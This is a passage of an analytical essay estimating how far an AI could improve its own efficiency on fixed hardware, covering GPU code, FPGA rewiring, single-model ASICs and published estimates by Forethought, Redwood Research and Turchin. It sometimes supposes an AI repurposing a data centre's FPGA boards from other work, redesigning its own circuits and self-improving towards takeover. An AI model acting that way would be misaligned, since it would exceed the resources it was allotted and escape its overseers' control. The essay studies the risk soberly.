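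The search was also inefficient, since about 180 candidates failed for every acceptable one. An AI that understood circuits could choose better changes than random ones, so it might go further. But nothing in these results suggests a gain of several orders of magnitude.

### What software can change on a fixed chip

A program on a CPU or GPU can choose which of the chip's instructions to run and in what order, but it cannot connect two gates that the manufacturer left unconnected, remove the clock or add a new instruction. Whitley and colleagues compare an FPGA's configuration file to assembly language, the lowest level of ordinary programming, with the difference that the file sets up a circuit instead of giving a series of instructions.

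Software has some physical effects on a fixed chip. On many processors it can raise the clock speed within limits set by the manufacturer, which recovers part of the safety margin. The gain is usually some tens of percent at most, and the chip runs hotter and is more likely to make errors. A program can also affect parts of the machine that it has no permission to use. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until bits in neighbouring rows flip. The cause is electrical interference between the rows, similar to what Thompson suspected in his unconnected cells. Rowhammer can corrupt data or break security, but it doesn't provide a faster way to compute.

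A program can also copy Thompson's method by trying many versions of itself on the real chip and keeping the fastest. The kernel-writing agents already work roughly like this, and they can exploit undocumented quirks of the chip's memory and timing. But these gains only raise utilisation. To exceed the chip's peak rate, an AI would need a different circuit, which on a GPU means a new chip.

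## What reconfigurable chips would add

The argument's optional sixth premise is that an AI able to rewire an FPGA would gain more than one that could change only software. The premise concerns circuits that, unlike Thompson's tone detector, engineers build within the ordinary rules of digital design. Some of these circuits already run language models.

### Inside an FPGA

The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that does the job of a logic gate. A table with six inputs stores 64 bits, one for each possible combination of input values, and outputs the bit for the current combination. The stored bits determine what the table computes. If the only stored 1 is for the combination of six ones, the table outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. With different stored bits, the same table can check whether the number of ones is odd. A flip-flop next to the table holds the result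 until the next clock tick.

*Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the other parts. AMD groups eight six-input lookup tables and 16 flip-flops into a logic block and repeats the block across the chip. The configuration opens or closes switches on the wires between blocks. Multipliers made from lookup tables take up a lot of space, so manufacturers also include ready-made arithmetic units, called DSP blocks. They scatter small blocks of memory among the logic too. The circuits inside the DSP and memory blocks are mostly fixed, but the configuration determines how the blocks connect. Newer boards for data centres also have a much larger memory next to the chip, as GPUs do.

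To produce a configuration, an engineer describes the circuit in a hardware description language and simulates it. A compiler translates the description into a list of lookup tables, flip-flops and other parts. It then chooses a place on the chip for each part and a route for each wire, and writes the configuration file. Placement and routing can take hours on a large chip, and one long route can slow the clock for the whole circuit. Loading the finished file is much quicker, and modern FPGAs can reload one region while the rest of the chip keeps working.

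### Where a custom circuit saves work

In Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI*, the computer engineer Aman Arora points out that an FPGA has no instructions to fetch or decode. Skipping these steps saves a lot compared with a CPU that fetches an instruction for every addition, but much less compared with a GPU, where one instruction can start a small matrix multiplication with hundreds of operations.

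A custom circuit can also use numbers of exactly the length a model needs. GPUs have arithmetic circuits for only a few lengths, such as 4, 8 and 16 bits, so a model that works well with three-bit parameters may still use four bits for each. An FPGA can store and process three-bit parameters directly, which makes a memory-bound program up to a third faster. Some DSP blocks can also be configured to do several short multiplications at once. Forcha and colleagues describe a block that can perform either one 27-bit by 18-bit multiplication or four 4-bit by 18-bit multiplications at the same time.

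Custom circuits also reduce memory traffic. On a GPU, one kernel often writes its results to memory and the next kernel reads them back, although programmers can avoid some of this traffic by merging kernels. On an FPGA, an engineer can connect the steps directly in a pipeline. In a pipeline with 100 stages and a 250 MHz clock, the first result takes 0.4 microseconds, and a new one can then arrive every 4 nanoseconds. Forcha and colleagues cite work in which merging neighbouring steps raised throughput by up to 40%.

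Against a well-programmed GPU, savings like these are worth tens of percent each. The FPGA needs them to make up for a large handicap.

### The price of flexibility

Wires, switches and configuration memory take up most of an FPGA's area, and each switch delays the signals that pass through it. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), by Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose, compared the same circuits built both ways in a 90-nanometre manufacturing process. Circuits made only of lookup tables and flip-flops took about 35 times as much area on the FPGA, were three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power for switching. At that size and speed, a given area of silicon does less than a hundredth of the work it could do as an ASIC. Circuits that also used the FPGA's ready-made blocks needed about 18 times the area, and Kuon and Rose estimated that very heavy use of those blocks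 could bring this below five times.

Those chips are now almost two decades old, but FPGAs are still less efficient than ASICs. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) modelled the carbon emissions from making and running FPGAs and ASICs of equal performance. For a single application, the FPGA's emissions were 164% higher because it was larger and used more energy. But one FPGA can be reused for several applications that would each need their own ASIC. When it served five, its emissions were 46% lower than those of the five ASICs combined. Carbon emissions are only an indirect measure of the gap in speed or area.

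A GPU's arithmetic units are fixed circuits, so they avoid most of this overhead. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists peak figures for a recent FPGA board, AMD's V80, and two GPUs made with similar processes. The FPGA's arithmetic rates are for the clock speed that the paper's own circuit reached.

| | AMD V80 (FPGA) | NVIDIA A100 (GPU) | AMD MI210 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (MHz) | 250 | 1,065 | 1,700 |
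| 8-bit operations (trillion a second) | 25 | 624 | 181 |
| 16-bit operations (trillion a second) | 5.3 | 312 | 181 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | 0.82 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Peak power (watts) | 190 | 300 | 300 |

The A100 GPU can perform 25 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the V80 FPGA, but it reads memory only 2.4 times as fast. The V80 also has 2.5 times as much memory on the chip itself, divided into about 15 times as many blocks, which a circuit can read at once. An FPGA is therefore most likely to compete with a GPU when a model writes text for a single user, because memory speed limits that work.

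### How FPGAs compare with GPUs on language models

Even for a single user, the comparison depends on how well the GPU is programmed. Patel and Singh describe FlightLLM, an FPGA design that ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 1.2 times as fast as an A100. A later study by He and colleagues found that better attention kernels and lower precision made an A100 run this model about 2.4 times as fast as before. With those changes, the GPU was 2 to 6.4 times as fast as the leading FPGA designs, including FlightLLM.

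LUT-LLM, their own design, tries to regain the lead by looking up answers in memory instead of multiplying. Most of a language model's arithmetic multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the products. LUT-LLM takes the inputs two at a time and replaces each pair with the nearest of 64 standard pairs. It does the same for the parameters with 16 standard pairs. That leaves only 64 × 16 = 1,024 possible answers, which it calculates in advance and stores in a table. Suppose the inputs are 6 and 3 and the parameters are 1 and 3. The exact answer is 6 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 15. If the nearest standard pair to the inputs is 6 and 2, and the parameters are already a standard pair, the table gives 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12.

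Errors of this size would ruin most calculations, but a model can learn to tolerate them. LUT-LLM retrained Qwen 3, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to work with the tables. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 33.1% to 30.8%, compared with 31.7% for a standard 8-bit method. Using the tables takes about a quarter of the usual arithmetic operations.

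The other recent comparison is in *SymbolicLight V2* (Liu, 2026), which describes a language model of the same name with 194 million parameters. Many of the model's intermediate values are exactly zero. Its circuit skips the parameters that those zeros would multiply, so it does not have to read them from memory.

| Design and FPGA board | Model | GPU and number format | Speed relative to the GPU |
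|---|---|---|---|
| LUT-LLM, AMD V80 | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | MI210, 8-bit | 3.29 |
| LUT-LLM, AMD V80 | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | A100, 16-bit | 1.46 |
| LUT-LLM, AMD V80 | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | A100, 8-bit | 1.21 |
| LUT-LLM, AMD V80 | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | A100, 4-bit | 1.10 |
| LUT-LLM, AMD V80 (extrapolated) | Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | A100, 4-bit | 0.8 |
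| SymbolicLight V2, AMD U50C | 194 million parameters | RTX 5090, 32-bit | 1.58 |

The largest figure, 3.29, is the least informative, because the MI210 could not use the fast low-precision kernels that the A100 had. The A100 was better tuned, with those kernels and a widely used serving program, but it also seems to have run far below its limit. LUT-LLM reads about 1.25 bytes of tables and labels for each parameter, at about 250 billion bytes a second, so it can generate at most about 118 tokens a second. If that is 1.21 times the A100's speed with 8-bit numbers, the A100 generated fewer than 100 tokens a second. The A100's memory could deliver all 1.7 billion parameters nearly 1,200 times a second, so by this rough calculation it reached only about 8% of the speed its memory allowed.

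A likely reason is that the model is so small. Starting each kernel takes a fixed amount of time, which is a large share of the total on a small model, and the memory sits idle meanwhile. He and colleagues note that GPUs use their bandwidth poorly on small models at low precision, and warn that this may not hold for larger ones. Their extrapolation to 32 billion parameters puts LUT-LLM behind the 4-bit A100. On the small model, LUT-LLM leads the A100 with low-precision numbers by at most 21%, so a modest improvement in the GPU's code could erase the lead.

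Liu's comparison has a similar weakness. The GPU worked with 32-bit numbers, while the FPGA used 8-bit parameters and whole-number arithmetic. At 407 tokens a second, the RTX 5090 read at most about 320 billion bytes of parameters a second, less than a fifth of what its memory can deliver. In a separate test, switching the GPU to 8-bit parameters made it slower, which again suggests that something other than memory was limiting its speed. The FPGA's lead also shrinks with longer prompts, from 1.58 times at 32 tokens to 1.22 times at 256.

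These figures leave out the time to read the prompt, which the FPGA processes one token at a time. Including that time, the FPGA averaged about 337 tokens a second over three prompt lengths, and another RTX 5090 averaged about 320 in the separate test. Liu also reports that SymbolicLight V2 performs worse than an ordinary model trained on the same budget, so a fair comparison would run the ordinary model on the GPU.

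FPGAs have a clearer advantage in energy. LUT-LLM generated 3.05 to 6.60 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the GPUs, and Liu estimates that the U50C board used 89% less energy per token than the RTX 5090. Only two of the 25 studies that Forcha and colleagues reviewed gave energy efficiency against a common GPU baseline. Lower energy use would reduce electricity bills, but it would make an installed machine faster only if power or cooling had been preventing it from using all its chips.

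All the speeds in the table are for one user at a time. An AI running many copies of itself would use batching, and arithmetic speed would then matter more. At two operations per parameter, the V80's peak allows a total of about 7,400 tokens a second from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, or about 29,000 if lookups save three-quarters of the operations. The A100's peak allows about 184,000. Both chips would fall short of these limits in practice, but a small advantage elsewhere would not close the gap.

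### What rewiring adds to three machines

The value of rewiring depends on the machine the AI already has. It adds nothing in a cluster of GPUs with no reconfigurable parts, which is the most common case because most AI runs on GPUs. A GPU can simulate an FPGA circuit, but it needs many instructions to reproduce what the circuit does in one clock cycle, so running the original calculation directly is faster.

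Some data centres also have FPGA boards. Microsoft installed them across its servers in a project called Catapult, and Forcha and colleagues report that the boards cut the delay of Bing searches by 25% while roughly doubling the number of searches the system could handle. Microsoft later used FPGAs to run neural networks in Project Brainwave.

Suppose an AI has so far used only the 1,000 A100s in a data centre, but may also use its 100 V80 boards. If it runs small 8-bit models for one user at a time, each board does the work of 1.21 GPUs, so the boards add about 12% to the total speed. For a 32-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers, they add 8%. With large batches they add less than 2%, even with LUT-LLM's savings. Even one board for every GPU, which would be unusually many, would only slightly more than double the speed in the best of these cases.

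That example favors the FPGAs because it assumes the boards are idle. If they already handle searches or network traffic, the AI would have to take them off that work, and capacity taken from other work isn't part of the overhang. The boards may also be old. Sudarshan and colleagues give FPGAs a typical life of 12 to 15 years, compared with 2 to 8 for GPUs and ASICs. The U280, an earlier board used in several language-model projects, reads its fast memory at only about 460 billion bytes a second.

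Splitting one model between GPUs and FPGAs also means moving data between them, which can slow the model down. In *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration*, Ando, Eto and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen 3 models on a reconfigurable accelerator attached to an ordinary processor, and data transfer between the two became the main bottleneck. An AI could avoid this by running a complete small model on each FPGA board, but then the boards could not speed up a single copy of a large model.

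A system built wholly on FPGAs could speed up the most, but the gain depends heavily on how efficient its circuit is to begin with. Suppose a V80 is configured as one simple processor that runs at 250 MHz and takes five clock cycles for each multiplication and addition. It performs 100 million operations a second, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes 34 seconds to produce a token. The board's memory could deliver all the parameters, at one byte each, about 480 times a second, so a better circuit could be up to 16,000 times as fast.

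This is the FPGA's equivalent of the plain Python program that multiplied matrices, and nobody would run a serious AI that way. If the chip held 1,000 of these processors and they shared the work perfectly, the remaining gain would fall to about 16 times. A capable AI would more likely start from a specialised circuit. In a comparison by He and colleagues, LUT-LLM was 5.6 times as fast as Allo, 1.9 times as fast as InTAR and 1.6 times as fast as FlightLLM, three such designs simulated on the same V80 board. Part of that gain came from the lookup method and the retrained model rather than the new wiring.

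Liu's results separate the effects better because the model stayed the same. Three successive circuits on one U50C generated 475, 544 and 643 tokens a second, a total gain of 36%. The first improvement came from skipping parameters multiplied by zero, and the second from not loading the empty part of a cache. The second improvement disappeared with the longest prompt tested, which filled the cache. A programmer could also make that second change on a GPU.

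LUT-LLM reads its tables at less than a third of the V80's full memory speed, so a better circuit might be up to 3.3 times as fast without reading any less data. But much of an all-FPGA system's gain would only help it catch up with a GPU system. By He's figures, the Allo design would run at about a fifth of the speed of the A100 with 8-bit numbers, and a 5.6-fold improvement would take it just past that GPU.

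Training is harder still, because it needs high arithmetic rates and usually numbers with more bits. Converting Qwen 3 to lookup tables took He's team about 10 hours on A100s. One V80 running at the same share of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 590 hours, or 25 days. Patel and Singh conclude that FPGAs cannot approach leading GPUs in training. An AI confined to FPGAs could speed up the model it already has, but it would have far less computation for making a better one.

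### Networks made of lookup tables

Most of these designs still use the FPGA for multiplication, which is what it does worst. A neural network designed for the chip could instead use the lookup tables as its neurons, the small units that make up the network. A neuron with six one-bit inputs fits into one table, however complicated the relation between its inputs and output. It needs no multiplication, and because its behaviour is part of the circuit, it doesn't fetch parameters from memory.

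Suppose a large FPGA has 2.5 million lookup tables and a 250 MHz clock. If every table did useful work on every tick, the chip would perform 625 trillion lookups a second. That is 25 times the V80's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, and the gain would be larger if each lookup replaced several operations. This is the best case for premise 6. But the A100's peak rate for 8-bit operations is also about 625 trillion a second, so even with every table in use, the FPGA would outperform it only if each lookup replaced more than one operation on average.

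The main difficulty is the size of the tables. Each extra input bit doubles the number of combinations, so a neuron with 12 one-bit inputs needs 4,096 stored bits, which fill 64 tables of 64 bits each. A neuron with 24 such inputs would need more than 260,000 tables. Neurons in language models commonly have thousands of inputs, so a lookup network has to limit each neuron to a few connections and combine information some other way.

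Capacity is just as restrictive. The chip's 2.5 million tables hold 160 million bits in total, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes 6.8 billion bits at four bits per parameter. Even if every table bit could replace a bit of the model, the smaller model would need more than 40 chips, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,750.

The published results are consistent with this. Forcha and colleagues describe FINN, a 2017 design whose parameters and intermediate values are each a single bit. Multiplication is then a check of whether two bits match, and the circuit counts the matches without using any DSP blocks. FINN classified 12.3 million images of handwritten digits a second, 48 times as many as earlier work. Its accuracy was 95.8% on the digits but only 80.1% on CIFAR-10, where entrants in the training speedrun must reach 94%. The 48-fold gain came from both a simpler network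 and a better circuit, and the comparison was not with a GPU.

Newer designs try to extend the method to larger networks. TLMAC (2024) uses the same tables for several groups of parameters and feeds in the inputs one bit at a time, so that the number of tables no longer grows exponentially. These changes made it possible to run networks that are far larger than the digit networks and can classify ordinary photographs. But according to He and colleagues, the earlier lookup designs proved efficient only for networks of up to about 10 million parameters. LUT-LLM handles a model 170 times that size by keeping its tables in ordinary memory, but it loses the main advantage of the earlier designs, whose neurons never fetch anything from memory.

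A much larger gain is therefore plausible for a small network that has to answer in a fraction of a microsecond. For a language model, it would require someone, perhaps an AI, to find a kind of network that learns as well as a Transformer with very few connections per neuron. That would be an algorithmic discovery as well as a new circuit, so GPUs might benefit from part of it too.

### Can an AI design the circuits?

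AI already does some circuit design. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of small standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. A tool called NVCell, which learns by trial and error, now does it overnight on one GPU and matches or beats the human designs on size, power and delay. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google adopted the change for a future AI chip.

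In both cases the AI improved a well-defined part whose quality a program could measure. LUT-LLM required a new number format, a way to retrain the model, a circuit to find the nearest standard pair and a plan for dividing the chip's memory. Each depended on the others. Arora's group uses machine learning for part of this problem, narrowing down millions of possible FPGA configurations to help engineers find good ones faster.

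An AI could do much of the search by calculation, ruling out bad designs with formulas so that it needs to compile only a few. He et al. wrote formulas for the time each method would take before they built anything. For one small layer, the formulas predicted 8,256 clock cycles with standard pairs for the inputs alone, 1,090 for the parameters alone, and 569 for both.

Compilation still makes trial and error far slower for FPGA circuits than for GPU kernels. If each circuit takes five hours to compile, 10,000 attempts take 50,000 hours, or three weeks on 100 servers. The AI would also need the manufacturer's compiler, because most manufacturers keep their configuration formats secret. The compiler runs on ordinary processors, so even a system that did all its AI work on FPGAs would need some conventional computers to redesign itself. The AI would be wise to test each new circuit on a spare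 board or region, because it might not be able to recover from loading a faulty configuration over its only working copy.

### Chips made for a single model

Some companies build chips for one type of AI, which are more specialised than an FPGA can be. Etched designs ASICs with the operations of a Transformer built into the circuit, and Taalas hard-wires particular models into silicon. Such a chip avoids the FPGA's losses in area and speed, so it could gain much more from specialisation.

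An AI on fixed hardware can't use this route, because somebody has to manufacture the chip. Designing a chip now takes about 18 months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to reduce this to weeks, but a factory would still have to make the chips and someone would have to install them. Both steps add hardware and involve people outside the AI's own machine.

Ando and colleagues report energy use up to 44 times lower than an RTX 4090 GPU's, but that figure is a projection for an ASIC that nobody had made. Their prototype ran on FPGAs, and the GPU was faster.

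If a data centre already has chips made for a single model, they count as fixed hardware, but an AI could change less about them than about a GPU. It could not run a different kind of network on them, and if the model's parameters are also built into the circuit, the AI could not even load an improved version of itself.

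## How the gains combine, and how far away the limit may be

At 40% utilisation, better code could make an AI system at most 2.5 times as fast, and shorter number formats might double its speed again. To gain a factor of 1,000 on the same chips, an AI would have to combine such gains with each other and with better methods. The argument's fourth premise is that separate gains multiply and that the combined gain makes the AI more capable. Gains multiply only if they remove different kinds of waste, and whether they make the AI more capable depends on how it uses them.

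### When gains multiply

If arithmetic is what limits a program, its running time is

time = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation).

A method that halves the operations and a rewrite that doubles utilisation together make a program four times as fast, because they change different terms. But a change to one term often affects the other. Suppose a program runs at 40% utilisation. A new method needs only a tenth of the operations, but it reads memory in a scattered order, so utilisation falls to 8% and the program becomes only twice as fast. If a programmer then tunes the new code until it reaches 40% again, it becomes five times faster. The total speedup is 10 times, not the 50 found by multiplying the tenfold saving by the fivefold speedup, because the tuning only restored the utilisation that the new method had lost.

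Two improvements can also remove the same waste. Suppose a GPU spends 30% of its time writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Merging the kernels could avoid all of this and make the program 1.43 times as fast. A custom circuit that passed results straight from one step to the next would give the same speedup. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.04, but replacing the merged kernels with the circuit would save no more of this time. Part of an FPGA's apparent advantage over a poorly programmed GPU comes from removing waste that better GPU code could also remove.

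Multiplying separate speedups can also underestimate the combined gain. If two kernels each take half of a program's running time, making either one ten times as fast makes the program 1.82 times as fast. Multiplying the two results gives 3.3, but speeding up both kernels makes the whole program ten times as fast.

No such formula predicts the overlap between changes to how a model learns, so researchers have to measure it. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, overlap removed about a third of the expected gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Some of the changes probably help with the same problem, such as keeping training stable, so each adds less when the others are present.

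### Copies, speed or a more capable model

An AI with spare computation can run more copies of itself, run each copy faster, or train a more capable successor. A factor of 1,000 means something different in each case.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simple model to compare the first two. In this model, the pace of AI research rises with the number of AI researchers to the power of 0.3 and with their thinking speed to the power of 0.5, though these exponents are largely guesses. A thousand times as many copies would therefore speed up research about 8 times, while copies that thought a thousand times as fast would speed it up about 32 times. Both results are far below 1,000 because research also needs computation for experiments, which the model holds constant. Extra copies help less than extra speed because they have to divide up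 the work.

Speed is also harder to buy than copies, because chips that share a model have to exchange results several times in every layer of the network. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives a rough formula for the time per token:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + bytes of parameters ÷ (*N* × memory bandwidth)

*N* is the number of chips. The first term is the time for the exchanges, which grows with *N*, and the second is the time for reading memory, which shrinks. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, stored at one byte per parameter and with 80 layers, would generate:

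| Chips per copy | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 8 | 264 |
| 16 | 310 |
| 64 | 208 |

A copy runs fastest on about 16 chips, and adding more slows it down. Even at 16 chips, it runs only 6.5 times as fast as on one. The formula leaves out many details, and a different network layout would do better at large sizes, but the formula shows why an AI with 100,000 GPUs can't think 100,000 times as fast.

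Suppose a better method shrinks the model to a hundredth of its size, with the same ability and the same number of layers. By Erdil's formula, it would run fastest on a single chip, at about 4,800 tokens a second. That is 15 times the previous best speed, and each copy would use one chip instead of 16, so the same chips could run 16 times as many copies. In practice, such a small model would run much slower than this, because starting each kernel takes a fixed time. A method that cut the arithmetic a hundredfold but still read all the parameters would not speed up a single copy.

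Forethought assumes that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four, because some improvements shrink the model while others reduce training and running compute by the same factor. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in training efficiency would cut running compute by a factor of 32 to 1,000.

The AI could instead put the whole saving into a more capable model. Based on toy experiments and studies of human productivity, Forethought guesses that doubling training efficiency in this way helps AI research as much as quadrupling the number of copies. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would be equivalent to about a million copies. The same saving could therefore be equivalent to 32 copies or a million, depending on how the AI uses it and whether the guess holds over such a long range.

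Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to combine all three. For an AI that already matches top human experts, its guess is that each tenfold increase in effective compute gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a twentyfold improvement in rank within a profession, such as moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. A thousandfold increase would then give 27 times as many copies, each about twice as fast and 8,000 times higher in rank. A millionfold increase would give roughly 1,000 times as many copies, but only four times the speed.

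Redwood Research suspects that rank understates progress beyond the best humans, and prefers to count standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Exam scores for two models are weak evidence for predictions about superhuman research, and the analysis is described there as more speculative than its author's usual work.

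### Two estimates of the distance to the limit

However an AI uses its gains, there must be a limit to how much any program can get out of the machine. Forethought has twice estimated how far away that limit is, both times starting from human learning. Forethought assumes that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, a person who becomes an expert over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, has used about 10²⁴ FLOP.

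Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), a rough research note, compares human learning with a future model two generations after GPT-4, which it estimates would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. The note adds 4 to 10 orders for improvements on human learning, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. It separately estimates the potential gains from better chips and from making more of them, neither of which is part of the overhang.

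The August paper, by Tom Davidson and a colleague, starts from the first AI that can fully automate AI research and assumes that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP. That is four orders of magnitude more than human learning takes, but the paper uses a range of two to six because both figures are so uncertain. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders gives a total of 6 to 16.

The 4 to 10 orders come from this list of guesses:

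| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a network as large as the brain | 10 | 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 | 10 |
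| Product | about 7,000 | about 90 trillion |

Multiplying the gains together gives about 4 orders of magnitude at the low end and 14 at the high end. Forethought thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it used its judgement to lower the top of the range to 10, a reduction by a factor of 10,000. If these gains overlapped as much as the ones in Gundlach's experiments, the range would shrink to about 2.6 to 9.4 orders. The high end would then be close to Forethought's 10, but the low end would be well below its 4. There is no particular reason to expect the same overlap, but there is also no reason to correct only the high end.

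### Where these estimates are weakest

The figure for human learning leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. An AI has to get the equivalent from its training or its programmers. The brain's rate of computation is also uncertain. If it were 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would take 10²⁶ FLOP, and the August paper's first gap would shrink from four orders of magnitude to two.

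That gap also depends on how inefficient the first such AI is. If its training took only 10²⁶ FLOP, it would start two orders of magnitude closer to human efficiency and have correspondingly less room to improve, as Yudkowsky's 1998 argument implies.

The largest entry in the list comes from extending a rule about language models to the brain. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network should train on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, but if it receives one piece of data per second, it gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. The Chinchilla formula then suggests that a model with a better ratio of data to parameters could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training. But nobody knows whether the formula applies to brains, and a second of sight and sound could count as many pieces of data rather than one.

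The remaining entries have even less support. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* asks why a better learning algorithm should improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million. Davidson replies that this entry is essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements and calls it "especially ungrounded". He had asked various people how much they thought efficiency could improve beyond the brain and had others review the results. He agrees that the range should have been much wider. The true limit could therefore be far above 16 orders of magnitude, or below 6.

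Even if the totals are right, they concern what an AI could learn from a fixed amount of training, not how much less computation the same ability could need. Forethought thinks the room for that reduction could be much smaller, because with too little computation the task becomes impossible. No one could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses for a single token. So a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the August range, doesn't mean that a data centre could eventually run 100 billion times as many copies of its present AI. If running AI became more efficient only because models got smaller, 11 orders in training would give 5.5 in running, or about 300,000 times as many copies, and even that may be out of reach.

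### Multiplying thirty improvements

In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) lists about 30 ways in which an AI might improve itself, guesses a factor for many of them, and multiplies the factors together. For a "young" AI, one that starts at roughly human level and has not yet taken over the world, the product is around 10³³. Turchin says this "can't be taken as a meaningful prediction".

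Most of that total comes from sources other than getting more out of a fixed machine. The table removes those sources step by step, using the lowest value wherever Turchin gives a range.

| Guesses included | Product |
|---|---|
| Everything a young AI could do | 6 × 10³³ |
| Without new hardware and other outside resources | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Without additional AIs as well | 2 × 10²² |
| Rewriting its own code only | 20,000 |

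The large drop at the end comes mainly from excluding learning. Turchin assigns a factor of about a million to passive learning, another million to simulations and active learning, and 1,000 to discovering important facts. Learning can make an AI much more capable, but it uses computation instead of saving it, and much of the material would have to come from outside the machine. The remaining 20,000 is the product of 2 for optimising and debugging code, 10 for new subprograms, 100 for a new core program and 10 for getting better at self-improvement. All these factors are estimates, not measurements. For an AI still confined to its first computer, Turchin expects a gain of only 10 to 1,000 times.

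Turchin also gives what he calls a conservative estimate, in which each of the 30 improvements is worth only a factor of two, for a total of 2³⁰, or about a billion. If ten of them needed new hardware or outside resources, 2²⁰ would remain, or about a million. But the total depends on how finely the list is divided, since splitting one improvement into two entries doubles it without adding anything the AI could do. Turchin supports the multiplication with a result from computer chess, where the benefits of faster processors and of more processors multiplied. Both of those are hardware improvements, so the result is little evidence of whether the benefits of 30 software changes would also multiply.

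### Two worked estimates

Factors from earlier measurements suggest smaller gains. The table gives estimates of how much an AI could reduce the computing time it needs to train a model of a given ability, first on a well-tuned GPU system and then with untuned research code. The label shows whether each factor is measured, inferred from measurements or assumed.

| Source of gain | Tuned GPU system | Untuned research code |
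|---|---|---|
| Better code on the same chips | 1.5 (assumed: utilisation rises from 40% to 60%) | 52 (measured: Mythos Preview's average in Anthropic's test) |
| Shorter number formats | 2 (inferred: four bits instead of eight) | 1 (assumed: the 52 may already include this) |
| Catching up with known methods and data | 1 (assumed: already up to date) | 3.9 (inferred: three years behind, at 1.57 times a year) |
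| New methods and data | 15 (assumed) | 15 (assumed) |
| Rewired circuits | 1 (inferred: a GPU's circuit is fixed) | 1 (inferred: a GPU's circuit is fixed) |
| Total | 45 | about 3,000 |

The factor of 15 for new methods and data equals the gain that Patel and Han measured on small models between 2019 and 2025. Nobody knows whether an AI could find another gain that large, and the estimate for the tuned system depends almost entirely on it. Without that factor, the total gain is 3. With the roughly 700-fold gain that Ho's rate implies for six years, the total would be about 2,100. A tuned system can therefore reach a factor of 1,000 only if new methods and data supply a factor of more than 300.

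The factor of 52 in the research-code total was measured on Anthropic's CPU-only code, but few AI research programs start out that slow. Raising utilisation from the 8% in one stage of *EngGPT2* to 40% would give a factor of only 5, and the total would fall to about 290. If all the factors overlapped as strongly as Gundlach's, the table's totals would be about 13 and 220.

The columns differ because the two systems start with different amounts of waste, though both could end up equally efficient. The larger total fits an experiment, or a new kind of AI that its developers have not had time to tune. A company that runs an expensive AI on thousands of GPUs is likely to be much closer to the first column.

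With its factor of 45, the tuned system could train a successor with 45 times the effective compute. If the gains were used to run more copies of the same ability instead, the factor of 15 from methods and data would shrink to its square root, 3.9. Better code and shorter formats would multiply that by 3, assuming both help as much in running as in training, which gives about 12 times as many copies. A single chain of reasoning would run at most 8 times as fast, because higher utilisation doesn't help when memory is the limit.

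### What six orders of magnitude would mean in years

The low end of Forethought's August range is six orders of magnitude, far more than any of the worked estimates. A gain that large would take about 13 years if better methods tripled training efficiency every year, and about 8 years if they multiplied it by six, the range of rates that mostly human researchers have achieved. Forethought equates six orders with six years of progress, but its rate of ten times a year includes growth in hardware, which an AI on fixed machines would not have.

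By the same measure, the factor of 15 in the worked estimates is cautious. It equals only 1.5 to 2.5 years of progress at those rates, though it took six years at the slower rate that Patel and Han measured.

A gain of six orders of magnitude from software alone would be unprecedented. Ho's estimate for 2012 to 2023 is slightly more than four, and according to Gundlach, much of that appeared only because the machines grew. Forethought cites a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and gives the lack of much larger examples as a reason to doubt its own range. It also cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

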